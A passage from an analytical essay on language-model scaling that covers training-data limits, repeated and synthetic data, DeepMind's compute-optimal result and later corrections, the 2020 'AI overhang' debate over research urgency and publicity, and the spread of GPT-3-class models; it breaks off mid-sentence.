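By then the group had revised its estimate. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises the 2024 version of the paper, puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Two findings had changed the estimate:

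- Carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than hand-picked collections of books and papers. Web pages are far more plentiful, so this multiplied the high-quality stock by five.
- Developers can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality. This multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

Together, these raise the original estimate of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. Most of the increase came from learning to make better use of text that already existed in 2022. The readers who worried about data in 2020 had similarly underestimated how much text was available. The 410 billion tokens of web text collected for GPT-3 were only what remained of Common Crawl after OpenAI's filtering, but one reader treated them as practically all the text there was.

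According to Epoch AI, 300 trillion tokens of text are enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 160,000 times GPT-3's compute. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this would use up the text sooner. Epoch AI calculated that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on ten times the recommended amount. If all leading models were trained on a hundred times the recommended amount, the 300 trillion tokens would have run out by 2025.

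Private text would help less than its volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate in the 2024 version that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to the web's text would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion but delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Much of the text is also poor, and it belongs to competing companies that are unlikely to pool it.

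### What a second reading is worth

Most large language models before 2023 processed nearly all their text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this advice by training more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, with up to 1,500 passes over the same text. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of unrepeated text, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

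They fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth. With n passes over the same text, the model learns about as much as from a single pass over a larger collection, which is bigger by a factor of:

1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15))

| Passes | Equivalent amount of new text | Value per token processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the collection | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 66% |
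| 30 | 13.8 times | 46% |
| Unlimited | 16 times | Approaches zero |

Training on the same text for four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, but after about sixteen passes the gains shrink quickly. Too many passes can make a model worse. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through, which their formula does not predict. They also found that as compute grows, a developer who is short of text should increase the number of passes somewhat faster than the size of the model.

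In 2020, OpenAI had a collection of about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that training used only about half a pass over it. By these results, four full passes would have been worth almost 1.9 trillion new tokens. That was enough for a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute under the advice of the time, but less than four times under the 20-token rule. A firm that scaled up at once would therefore not have felt short of text, but only because the advice it followed called for too little.

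Code can also add to the supply of training data. In a discussion of the 2020 laws, the blogger who doubted that there would be enough text argued that adding a large amount of code from GitHub would help a model with programming but not much else. Gwern disagreed. He expected a model to learn general reasoning from code, and noted that GitHub also contains a lot of ordinary discussion. Muennighoff and colleagues later found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even when they tested the models only on natural language. This supports Gwern's view, at least for models of the size they tested.

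Researchers have since found that they can also get more from limited text by combining several models trained on it. In experiments with models of around 300 million parameters, the combination gave better results than the best single model.

### Training on what models write

A developer can also have a model write new training text. But the model may repeat its own mistakes, so a person or a program has to separate good output from bad. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that such synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer.

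Reinforcement learning uses the same advantage. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This requires problems and a way to mark answers, but very little new human prose. For example, 100,000 problems of 200 tokens each contain 20 million tokens. If the model tries each one 100 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 100 billion tokens to learn from.

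OpenAI applied this method on a large scale in its reasoning models, o1 and then o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In a December 2024 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that scaling had hit a wall only in a very narrow sense. He accepted that larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he thought the techniques behind o3 let scaling continue, through compute used both in training and when the model answers.

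By 2026, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check had become a standard part of training leading models. It only partly replaces human text. A model must first learn language and a great deal about the world from ordinary text, or it would almost never solve a hard problem and would have no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to work that a program can't check, such as writing a good history book.

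### How close the limit was by late 2026

The compute used in the largest known training runs gives a rough idea of how much text developers have needed. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would call for about 41 trillion tokens, or 14% of Epoch AI's estimated stock. That is probably an overestimate, because the total includes reinforcement learning and the rule covers only text prediction. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the rule gives at most 18 trillion tokens for each. Even with ten times as many tokens per parameter, such a model would need at most about 58 trillion.

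A shortage of training data therefore did not prevent a run with 100 or even 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. By early 2022 DeepMind had trained a model on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the 2020 advice called for at 100 times GPT-3's compute. By 2024 Meta had collected more than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires for the same compute. Filtering this much text took years, but developers did it while they were waiting for chips and learning to use them.

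A shortage of good new text may still have contributed to the weaker gains from larger models in late 2024. Developers also had other reasons to stop enlarging them, since big models are expensive to run and reinforcement learning brought more improvement for the same spending. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without the labs' figures on how much text they had left.

Anyone who wants to scale further by text prediction alone would reach the limit much sooner. A 90-day run on the whole of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre would need about 150 trillion tokens under the 20-token rule, half of the estimated stock. A commenter on the forum post *On AI Scaling* considered a 2028 run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP using a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more text for each active parameter. The commenter expected it to process 2,500 trillion tokens, perhaps by making 30 passes over 80 trillion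 tokens. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those passes would be as useful as about 1,100 trillion new tokens, so more than half of the processing would be wasted.

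## What the 2022 compute-optimal result did to the argument

In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. If so, OpenAI could have trained a better model than GPT-3 with the compute it had already used. This overhang came from how models were trained rather than from how little had been spent on them. The discovery made each dollar of compute worth more, which could mean the overhang had been larger than people thought, but it also raised the need for text, which could mean the overhang had been smaller.

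### Three estimates of the best split

DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It used them to estimate the best split of compute between model size and text in three ways:

- Researchers trained each model size four times, on amounts of text that ranged over a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then checked which run had the lowest loss.
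- They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each. For every budget, a medium-sized model had the lowest loss. Smaller models had too few parameters, and larger ones processed too little text before the compute ran out.
- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters (N), and the third is the loss that comes from having a limited number of training tokens (D). With a fixed compute budget C, a larger model leaves less compute for text, because D = C / 6N. Substituting this into the formula and finding the minimum gives a simple condition for the best split:

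0.34 × (model-size term) = 0.28 × (text term)

The two terms should therefore be of similar size, which requires parameters and tokens to grow at similar rates.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues' advice (2020) | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

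With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. By DeepMind's first method, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would take 12 times GPT-3's compute. A model with a trillion parameters is the best choice only for a run with about 400 times GPT-3's compute.

DeepMind also compared the two rules directly on a small scale. With 10^21 FLOP, the optimal size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and about 2.8 billion under the new one. DeepMind trained both models, and the smaller one ended with a lower loss.

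### Gopher against Chinchilla

The main test used Gopher, DeepMind's largest model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates suggested that 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been better for that compute budget. DeepMind therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind treated the two compute budgets as equal, although Chinchilla's was about 17% larger by the simple rule that training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.

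| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% | – |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| PIQA (common sense about objects) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.0% |

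Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. Its average MMLU score was higher than the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had over seven times as many parameters and took about 50% more compute, on most of the tests that both models had taken.

DeepMind changed other things as well, so the comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla had a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens and a different mix of sources. DeepMind found that the new optimiser improved the results on its own. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen passages from the tests. DeepMind therefore put less weight on tests of pure text prediction than on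 exams such as MMLU. It had only these two large runs to compare and none at intermediate scales.

Chinchilla's lead of nearly eight points over Gopher on MMLU is still surprising, because a later, corrected version of the formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's. A firm that judged the new method only by its effect on loss could easily have thought it unimportant.

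### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

DeepMind argued that the 2020 advice to increase model size faster than training text came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their runs, so when they measured a run early, its learning rate had barely begun to fall and the model performed worse than it would have on a shorter schedule. According to DeepMind, this made training on less text look less effective than it was.

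Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that the schedule made little difference. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the 2020 method, then corrected its problems one at a time. The table gives their results on a large collection of web text.

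| Change to the method | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| None (2020 method) | C^0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | C^0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | C^0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | C^0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size | C^0.50 |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their batch size.

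The last layer turns the model's internal results into a probability for each token. In small models this takes up most of the computation, so leaving it out greatly understates how much compute they use. The error was about 90% for the smallest models and about 10% for the largest.

For every model, Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero over the first 3,000 updates of training, a stage called the warm-up. The smallest models would ideally have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they had to process more text than they needed. This made the difference between the amounts of text that small and large models require look smaller than it was.

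In the last step, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and still obtained DeepMind's exponent. Their result therefore supports DeepMind's conclusion but not its explanation of the earlier mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of that explanation, attributing the 2020 advice to measurements from early in training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used a corrected version of DeepMind's formula to simulate training 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. They measured the simulated models as the 2020 paper had, leaving out the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into numbers. This gave an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original formula. Both formulas give about 0.5 when all parameters are included.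 Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.74 without the tables and 0.49 with them. They did not identify the problem with the warm-up, perhaps because they were trying to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 rather than the original 0.88.

In both explanations, the error comes from small models, where the omitted parts matter most. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their trend largely to these models, and OpenAI then relied on it for a training run thousands of times larger.

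Finding the mistake did not require a large budget. The tuning runs and final experiments by Porian and colleagues took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. At the rental price of GPT-3's compute, they would have cost about $6,000. Porian and colleagues already knew the answer they were looking for, but the low cost shows that OpenAI faced few obstacles to finding a better training method in 2020.

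### How much compute GPT-3 wasted

DeepMind's formula makes it possible to estimate how much better GPT-3 could have been. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives:

loss = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

The text term is four times the model-size term, so GPT-3 was far from the best split. The same compute could have trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens:

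loss = 1.69 + 0.12 + 0.14 = 1.95

A developer who wanted only to match GPT-3's loss could have used less compute. When compute (C) is split optimally between model size and training data, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls as C^−0.154. That part is 0.312 for GPT-3 and 0.264 for the optimal model trained with the same compute, so GPT-3 used (0.312 / 0.264)^(1/0.154), or about three times, as much compute as its loss required.

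This estimate is probably too high, because there were mistakes in DeepMind's fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, then fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded the exponents. Rounding 0.2849 down to 0.28 was enough to raise the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is:

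loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The correction also removes an inconsistency in the original paper. The published formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, but DeepMind had used 20, in line with its other two methods. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

| Formula | GPT-3's loss | Best model for the same compute | Its loss | GPT-3's compute relative to what its loss required |
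|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 2.00 | 25 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | 1.95 | 3.0 times |
| Published, before rounding | 1.98 | 31 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 2.4 times |
| Corrected | 2.01 | 53 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens | 1.99 | 1.6 times |

The corrected figure is the best of the three. It means a $3.2 million run, at 2020 rental prices, could have matched the one that cost OpenAI $5.3 million.

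All three figures are rough. GPT-3 was about 11 times as large as the biggest model in DeepMind's experiments and was trained on different text, so these losses are not comparable with the ones OpenAI measured. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the graph only to within about 0.01, while the corrected formula puts GPT-3 just 0.016 above the best possible loss. The shape of the formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula and finds that, when both were fitted to a limited set of runs, the errors of DeepMind's formula were about six times as large as the newer one's in the most distant extrapolations. The two did about equally well when fitted to a full set.

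OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller and trained it on more data than the 2020 advice recommended. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan and colleagues' published rule recommends about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, such a model would have used over five times the compute it needed, compared with 1.6 times for the real GPT-3.

### A hundredfold run under the old advice

The waste would have been much greater in the projects predicted in the July 2020 forecast. A firm that started from GPT-3 and followed the 2020 advice with 100 times the compute would have trained a model with about 5 trillion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens.

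| Formula | Best parameters at 100 times GPT-3's compute | Best tokens | Compute used under the old advice, relative to what its loss required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 196 billion | 27 trillion | 15 times |
| Corrected | 562 billion | 9.3 trillion | 5 times |

At GPT-3's rental price, the firm would have paid about $530 million to reach a loss that a well-balanced run could have reached for $36 million by the published formula, or $108 million by the corrected one. So Google or Facebook might have wasted 80% or more of the money if it had rushed into such a project in the summer of 2020. This strengthens the case for waiting, or at least for running more small experiments first.

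The waste might have been even greater. The 5-trillion-parameter model would have had only 0.2 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind's experiments included a few runs with fewer than 0.4, and some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five worst runs out of their fit because the formula could not account for them, and they did not know why those runs did so badly.

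Following the old advice would still have produced a better model than GPT-3. By the corrected formula, it would have cut the reducible part of GPT-3's loss by 47%, compared with 60% for the best split. The 2020 forecasters were therefore right that a run with a hundred times the compute would bring a large improvement, but they did not know how much less compute the same improvement could take.

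### What LLaMA-13B adds

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about a trillion tokens. The model used about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, yet it beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks Meta reported. This seems to prove that developers in 2020 could have used their compute at least four times more efficiently.

However, the split between model size and text cannot explain the whole result. The corrected formula predicts a slightly worse loss for LLaMA-13B (2.05) than for GPT-3 (2.01), and the published formula also puts LLaMA-13B slightly behind. To match GPT-3, LLaMA-13B must have had other improvements equivalent to at least 2.9 times as much compute by the corrected formula, or 1.4 times by the published one.

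Better text and a better network design could together account for that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the design changes that became standard after 2017 and found that most of them cut compute by less than half. It also cites a comparison of web datasets in which the best of the older collections needed as little as a third of the compute to match the worst. Benchmark scores also track loss only loosely, since a model can score higher if its training text happens to resemble the tests.

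Some of these improvements had not yet been invented or tested in 2020. LLaMA-13B is good evidence of how much training methods improved in three years, but on its own, a better split of compute between model size and training data would have helped GPT-3 less than LLaMA-13B's results suggest.

Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 77 tokens per parameter, which made the model smaller than the corrected formula recommends for the lowest loss at that training compute. This took only about 18% more training compute than the recommended split would have needed to reach the same loss, and the smaller model took less compute to run.

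### Did the result enlarge the overhang or shrink it?

The case for a larger overhang is that a developer could use the discovery immediately, without buying more chips. A shortage of text would not have been a serious obstacle at GPT-3's scale either. Under the corrected formula, training would have required about a trillion tokens, and OpenAI could have come close by training twice on the 500 billion it had collected.

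A better split between model size and training data also reduces the computing power needed to run the finished model. A model with about 41 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3's loss while using less than a quarter of the computing power per answer. The difference is much greater for a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute. If that run produced a 5-trillion-parameter model, the computers that trained it could run only about 3.5 times as many copies as OpenAI's could run of GPT-3. With the 562 billion parameters that the corrected formula recommends, they could run about 31 times as many. The 2022 result therefore strengthens the concern that thousands of copies of a powerful system could appear as soon as training ends.

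The case for a smaller overhang is that money alone could no longer buy the best possible model. A firm that could afford a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have needed at least 9 trillion tokens to use that compute well, about 19 times as many as OpenAI had collected. On this view, the result made text the main constraint instead of money, and rich firms would need years to solve a shortage of text, while they could easily solve a shortage of money.

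But a discovery about the best split cannot make any particular run worse. The firm could still have trained its 5-trillion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, as the 2020 advice recommended, with the same loss. It could also have done better by training a 2.6-trillion-parameter model on four passes over the 500 billion tokens of text that OpenAI already had. By the corrected formula, and counting repeated text at its estimated value, this would have cut the waste from about fivefold to 2.5-fold. The shortage of text only limited how much the firm could gain from the discovery.

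The result also made the recommended model easier to divide among chips. Storing a 5-trillion-parameter model during training takes about 1,260 NVIDIA A100 chips, while the recommended 562-billion-parameter model fits on about 140. But the smaller model must process nine times as much text, which requires either nine times as many sequential updates or larger batches that may bring diminishing returns.

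The first reading is therefore closer to the truth, although the extra overhang was modest at GPT-3's scale. A 1.6-fold saving is small compared with the hundredfold increase that proponents thought firms could buy. The result mattered more for future models, because following the old advice would have wasted more compute as training runs grew.

### Gwern's forecast that models would stop growing

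If existing models were too large for their training compute, developers had little reason to build larger ones until they had enough compute for the existing sizes. In May 2022, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "parameter scaling halts". Google had announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, the month before, and Gwern expected it to be the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Gwern also expected somebody to train models of PaLM's size fully, perhaps by continuing to train existing ones. Gwern thought these models would gain new abilities, but that few people would have enough access to discover them.

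The forecast has held up well among leading models of known size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM but used 15 times as much compute. It was trained on about 38 tokens per parameter, so it also fulfilled Gwern's prediction of a fully trained model on roughly PaLM's scale, though it came two months after the two-year period Gwern was considering. Gwern was wrong about access, since Meta let anyone download the model.

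The record is incomplete because OpenAI never published GPT-4's size. GPT-4 was rumoured to be a mixture-of-experts model. Gwern's forecast did not cover such models, some of which had passed a trillion total parameters before 2022.

The compute-optimal result explains only the beginning of this pause. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would justify a dense model with about 2 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as PaLM. By then, developers also wanted small models because they cost less to run.

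### Other improvements in training methods

The new split was one of many improvements that let developers do more with the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the combined effect of these improvements from the results of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For the largest models of the time, they estimated that the new split cut the compute needed two- to fourfold, or 8 to 17 months of progress at that rate. The 1.6-fold reduction for GPT-3 would equal about six months. They estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

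At that rate, a developer in July 2024 could have done as much with GPT-3's compute as one in 2020 could have with about 60 times more. But most of this saving was not an overhang in 2020, because nobody yet knew how to achieve it. A training-method overhang becomes a practical danger when a large improvement arrives suddenly and many people can use it immediately. Any lab could adopt the new split after reading one paper, but the improvement was small.

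The average rate may also mislead readers about who can benefit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the savings to particular inventions and found that most of the changes they tested helped only a little. Two changes made up 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and the switch to DeepMind's split. Both saved more in larger runs. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed about 3,400-fold, of which the new split contributed a factor of 3.7. In very small runs, the total reduction could be as low as 20-fold.

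This matters for the fear that somebody will discover a method that makes powerful AI possible on ordinary computers. If the biggest savings in compute appear only in large training runs, a small group would gain little from them and might not notice them in its experiments. Developers with the most compute would benefit most, and limits on compute would slow both the discovery and the use of better methods.

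The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to runs at least about 100,000 times larger. When they changed the gap between the two networks' scaling exponents by a quarter, the total saving ranged from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold, even with the predictions anchored to their measurements. Their figure for the new split relies on DeepMind's uncorrected formula and assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule exactly. OpenAI had not, so its real gain from switching was smaller.

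Better data may also explain much of what researchers have counted as better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, reports small-scale tests of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets brought most of the improvement in these tests, but the article describes the conclusion that data drove most of the progress in those years as a naive interpretation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers it possible that data drove most of the progress, and warns that changing some assumptions can alter estimates of progress by almost a factor of ten. If data quality was the main cause, much of the training-method overhang in 2020 came from text already on the web that developers had not yet learned to select.

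## Overhang as a reason for urgency

Some people who thought developers could afford much larger models concluded that AI safety researchers had to hurry. The bold July 2020 forecast was Andy Jones's post on the forum LessWrong, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, and he was worried that the answer was yes. Commenters soon began discussing what safety researchers should work on and whether it was wise to publicise the argument at all.

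### From a large budget to a short deadline

The reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Several firms can pay for a model with 100 times GPT-3's training compute.
2. If only money separates GPT-3 from that model, a single decision by one firm can produce it, and outsiders may hear of it only when it is finished.
3. The firm can go straight to the largest model it can afford, so nobody gets to study the sizes in between.
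4. The larger model has dangerous abilities that GPT-3 lacks.
5. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore has months rather than years to prepare.

The scaling laws predict only loss, so they do not support the claim about dangerous abilities. Jones made his own forecast conditional on a model 1,000 times larger being able to design better algorithms and hardware. In that case, he expected something like the "slow takeoff" described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, with world output doubling in four years.

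GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition showed that a model could gain a skill that trends in its loss did little to predict. A dangerous skill might appear the same way, but nobody could say how likely that was. Even a small chance was enough reason for some researchers to prepare for a sudden jump in capabilities, though it was a weaker reason for the whole field to drop its long-term projects.

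A hundredfold increase in compute would have taken more than a year and so many chips that NVIDIA, at least, would have had some warning, so the claim that only money stood in the way was also too strong for an increase of that size. But OpenAI already had enough chips for a tenfold increase, and the concern that a lab could secretly skip intermediate model sizes was justified for a jump that large.

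One reader found the high cost of training reassuring, because an AI system could not quickly retrain itself into something more powerful. Gwern disagreed, because once somebody has paid for the first training run, adapting the model to a related task takes far less compute, and GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from examples alone. The owner can also build the model into other systems. On this view, the high cost delays the first powerful model but gives people little extra time once it exists.

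### Changing careers and research plans

Jones acknowledged in his retraction that he had reacted more strongly than almost anyone he knew. He wrote under *Are we in an AI overhang?* that he first mentioned "AI anxiety" in his diary on 3 June 2020, next to a link to Gwern's newsletter. He then dropped what he was doing to work on AI safety. His later comments, collected on LessWrong in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, include answers to questions from people interested in jobs at Anthropic.

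Other people changed their minds more slowly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote in July 2021 that "prosaic alignment might be the only kind we get" and that the deadline might be very early, according to another forum post, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*. Prosaic alignment means making AI safe when developers build it with roughly today's methods. The post also reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, had turned towards transformers because of OpenAI's work.

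Jones thought much existing safety research would help with a hypothetical kind of AI rather than the kind companies were building. He attributed this to researchers preparing for the worst case, in which a harmless-looking program improves itself into something dangerous. He considered it fairly lucky that the alarm had come from a language model instead.

A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* tested this criticism by imagining a small safety organisation that, in 2010, had worked on scaled-up versions of that year's best AI systems. Much of its work would have led nowhere, but early concrete results might have attracted talent and money that it could have moved to neural networks once they began to outperform other approaches. It might also have become a laughing stock by 2015 and discredited the whole field. Another commenter thought that such a group could at least have built datasets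 of human preferences, which were scarce then and which nearly every approach to alignment needs.

Researchers also had good reasons not to switch to working on systems like GPT-3. Some might think that AI built with current methods was almost impossible to make safe, and so focus on futures in which powerful AI arrives late and by another route. Others doubted that current methods would lead to powerful AI, or saw no useful project to start. Switching also slows a researcher down. If it cut productivity to 60% of its previous level for a long period, the new work would have to be about 1.7 times as valuable per unit of output to compensate. A short deadline makes this worse because it leaves less time to recover the loss.

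### Whether to publicise the argument

The case for urgency is also an argument that a company could gain a great deal by spending more. One reader planned to share the discussion on Reddit and Hacker News. A second reader was unsure this was a good idea, and objected in particular to Gwern's long comment on why Google and DeepMind had not scaled up. The second reader considered OpenAI more altruistic than most AI groups and called the comment "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". The objection applies equally to Jones's post, which estimated the price of a larger model and named firms that could pay it.

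Jones replied that executives would find it easy to ask why a competitor had something they lacked. He expected that the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were already arguing about it. He was more puzzled that OpenAI had begun offering GPT-3 to outside developers, which gave everyone compelling evidence of what the model could do. Another commenter answered that having a thought is much easier than redirecting a large organisation, as carmakers had shown with electric cars.

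This reply does not fit well with Jones's definition of an overhang, which requires that nobody has realised what is possible. If executives already knew, the post told them nothing new, but an overhang was also less likely. If they did not know, the post might have alerted them. Jones later admitted that firms had not responded, which suggests that his post did little to speed them up, at least in its first nine months.

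Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's editor, had the same worry before he promoted the post to the site's list of recommended articles. He discussed with others whether it might encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety, and decided that it added little risk. When Jones asked why, Habryka said that open discussion of an overhang would help people coordinate. He added that many machine-learning researchers already held similar views, and that this post paid more attention to safety than the next one on the subject probably would. He also said that LessWrong's recommendations mostly reached people who cared about safety, and that the post was already popular on Hacker News.

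The last of these reasons is easy to check. Readers of the technology site Slashdot (2020) were discussing the post by 28 July, so Habryka could no longer have kept it quiet. This is a good defence of promoting the post, but not of writing it. His point about coordination is harder to assess because it depends on readers changing their plans, and few seem to have done so.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing models

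EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, went further than Jones and argued that it was impossible to keep such models from spreading. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had been more cautious in 2019, when he tried to replicate GPT-2 and people from MIRI persuaded him not to release the result because it would set a bad precedent. In 2021 he told VentureBeat that the commoditisation of models like GPT-3 was "part of an inevitable trend", whatever his group did.

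EleutherAI published its full case for releasing its models in 2021. InfoQ (2021), reporting on the group's latest model, GPT-J, describes Leahy's justification as a response to concerns about misuse. EleutherAI argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Anyone with enough money could now build one, and OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI also thought that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and called it "futile" to try to keep the technology from them. It listed six other large models as evidence that well-funded groups were already catching up.

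EleutherAI's other main reason was safety research. Studying how a network works internally requires the model itself, which OpenAI did not provide, and some abilities appear only in large models. Since GPT-3 had existed for about a year without a catastrophe, the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. Researchers could therefore study them before more dangerous ones arrived. EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do.

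The percentages are assertions rather than measurements. The exception for very large models matters because withholding one is useful only if others cannot soon build their own. EleutherAI's case therefore depends on how much money and skill it takes to copy a model.

### Who could replicate GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) investigated this through case studies of nine language models. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But nobody completed a deliberate replication or released an equally good model until Meta published OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. OpenAI's estimate of its lead was therefore about right for its strongest competitor but far too short for everyone who depended on an open release.

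Cottier found 13 models comparable to GPT-3 by September 2022. He was 85% confident that each came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. EleutherAI had not matched GPT-3. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about 30% of GPT-3's training compute and performed clearly worse, even though a cloud company had donated the compute.

Replication had nevertheless become much cheaper. The ranges in the table are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals.

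| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration | 92 days | 78 days |

By these figures, the cost of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, mostly because of better chips. Using the lower estimate of $5.3 million for GPT-3's run, the cost fell only about threefold.

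A skilled team also needs less money. Cottier modelled the total compute budget as:

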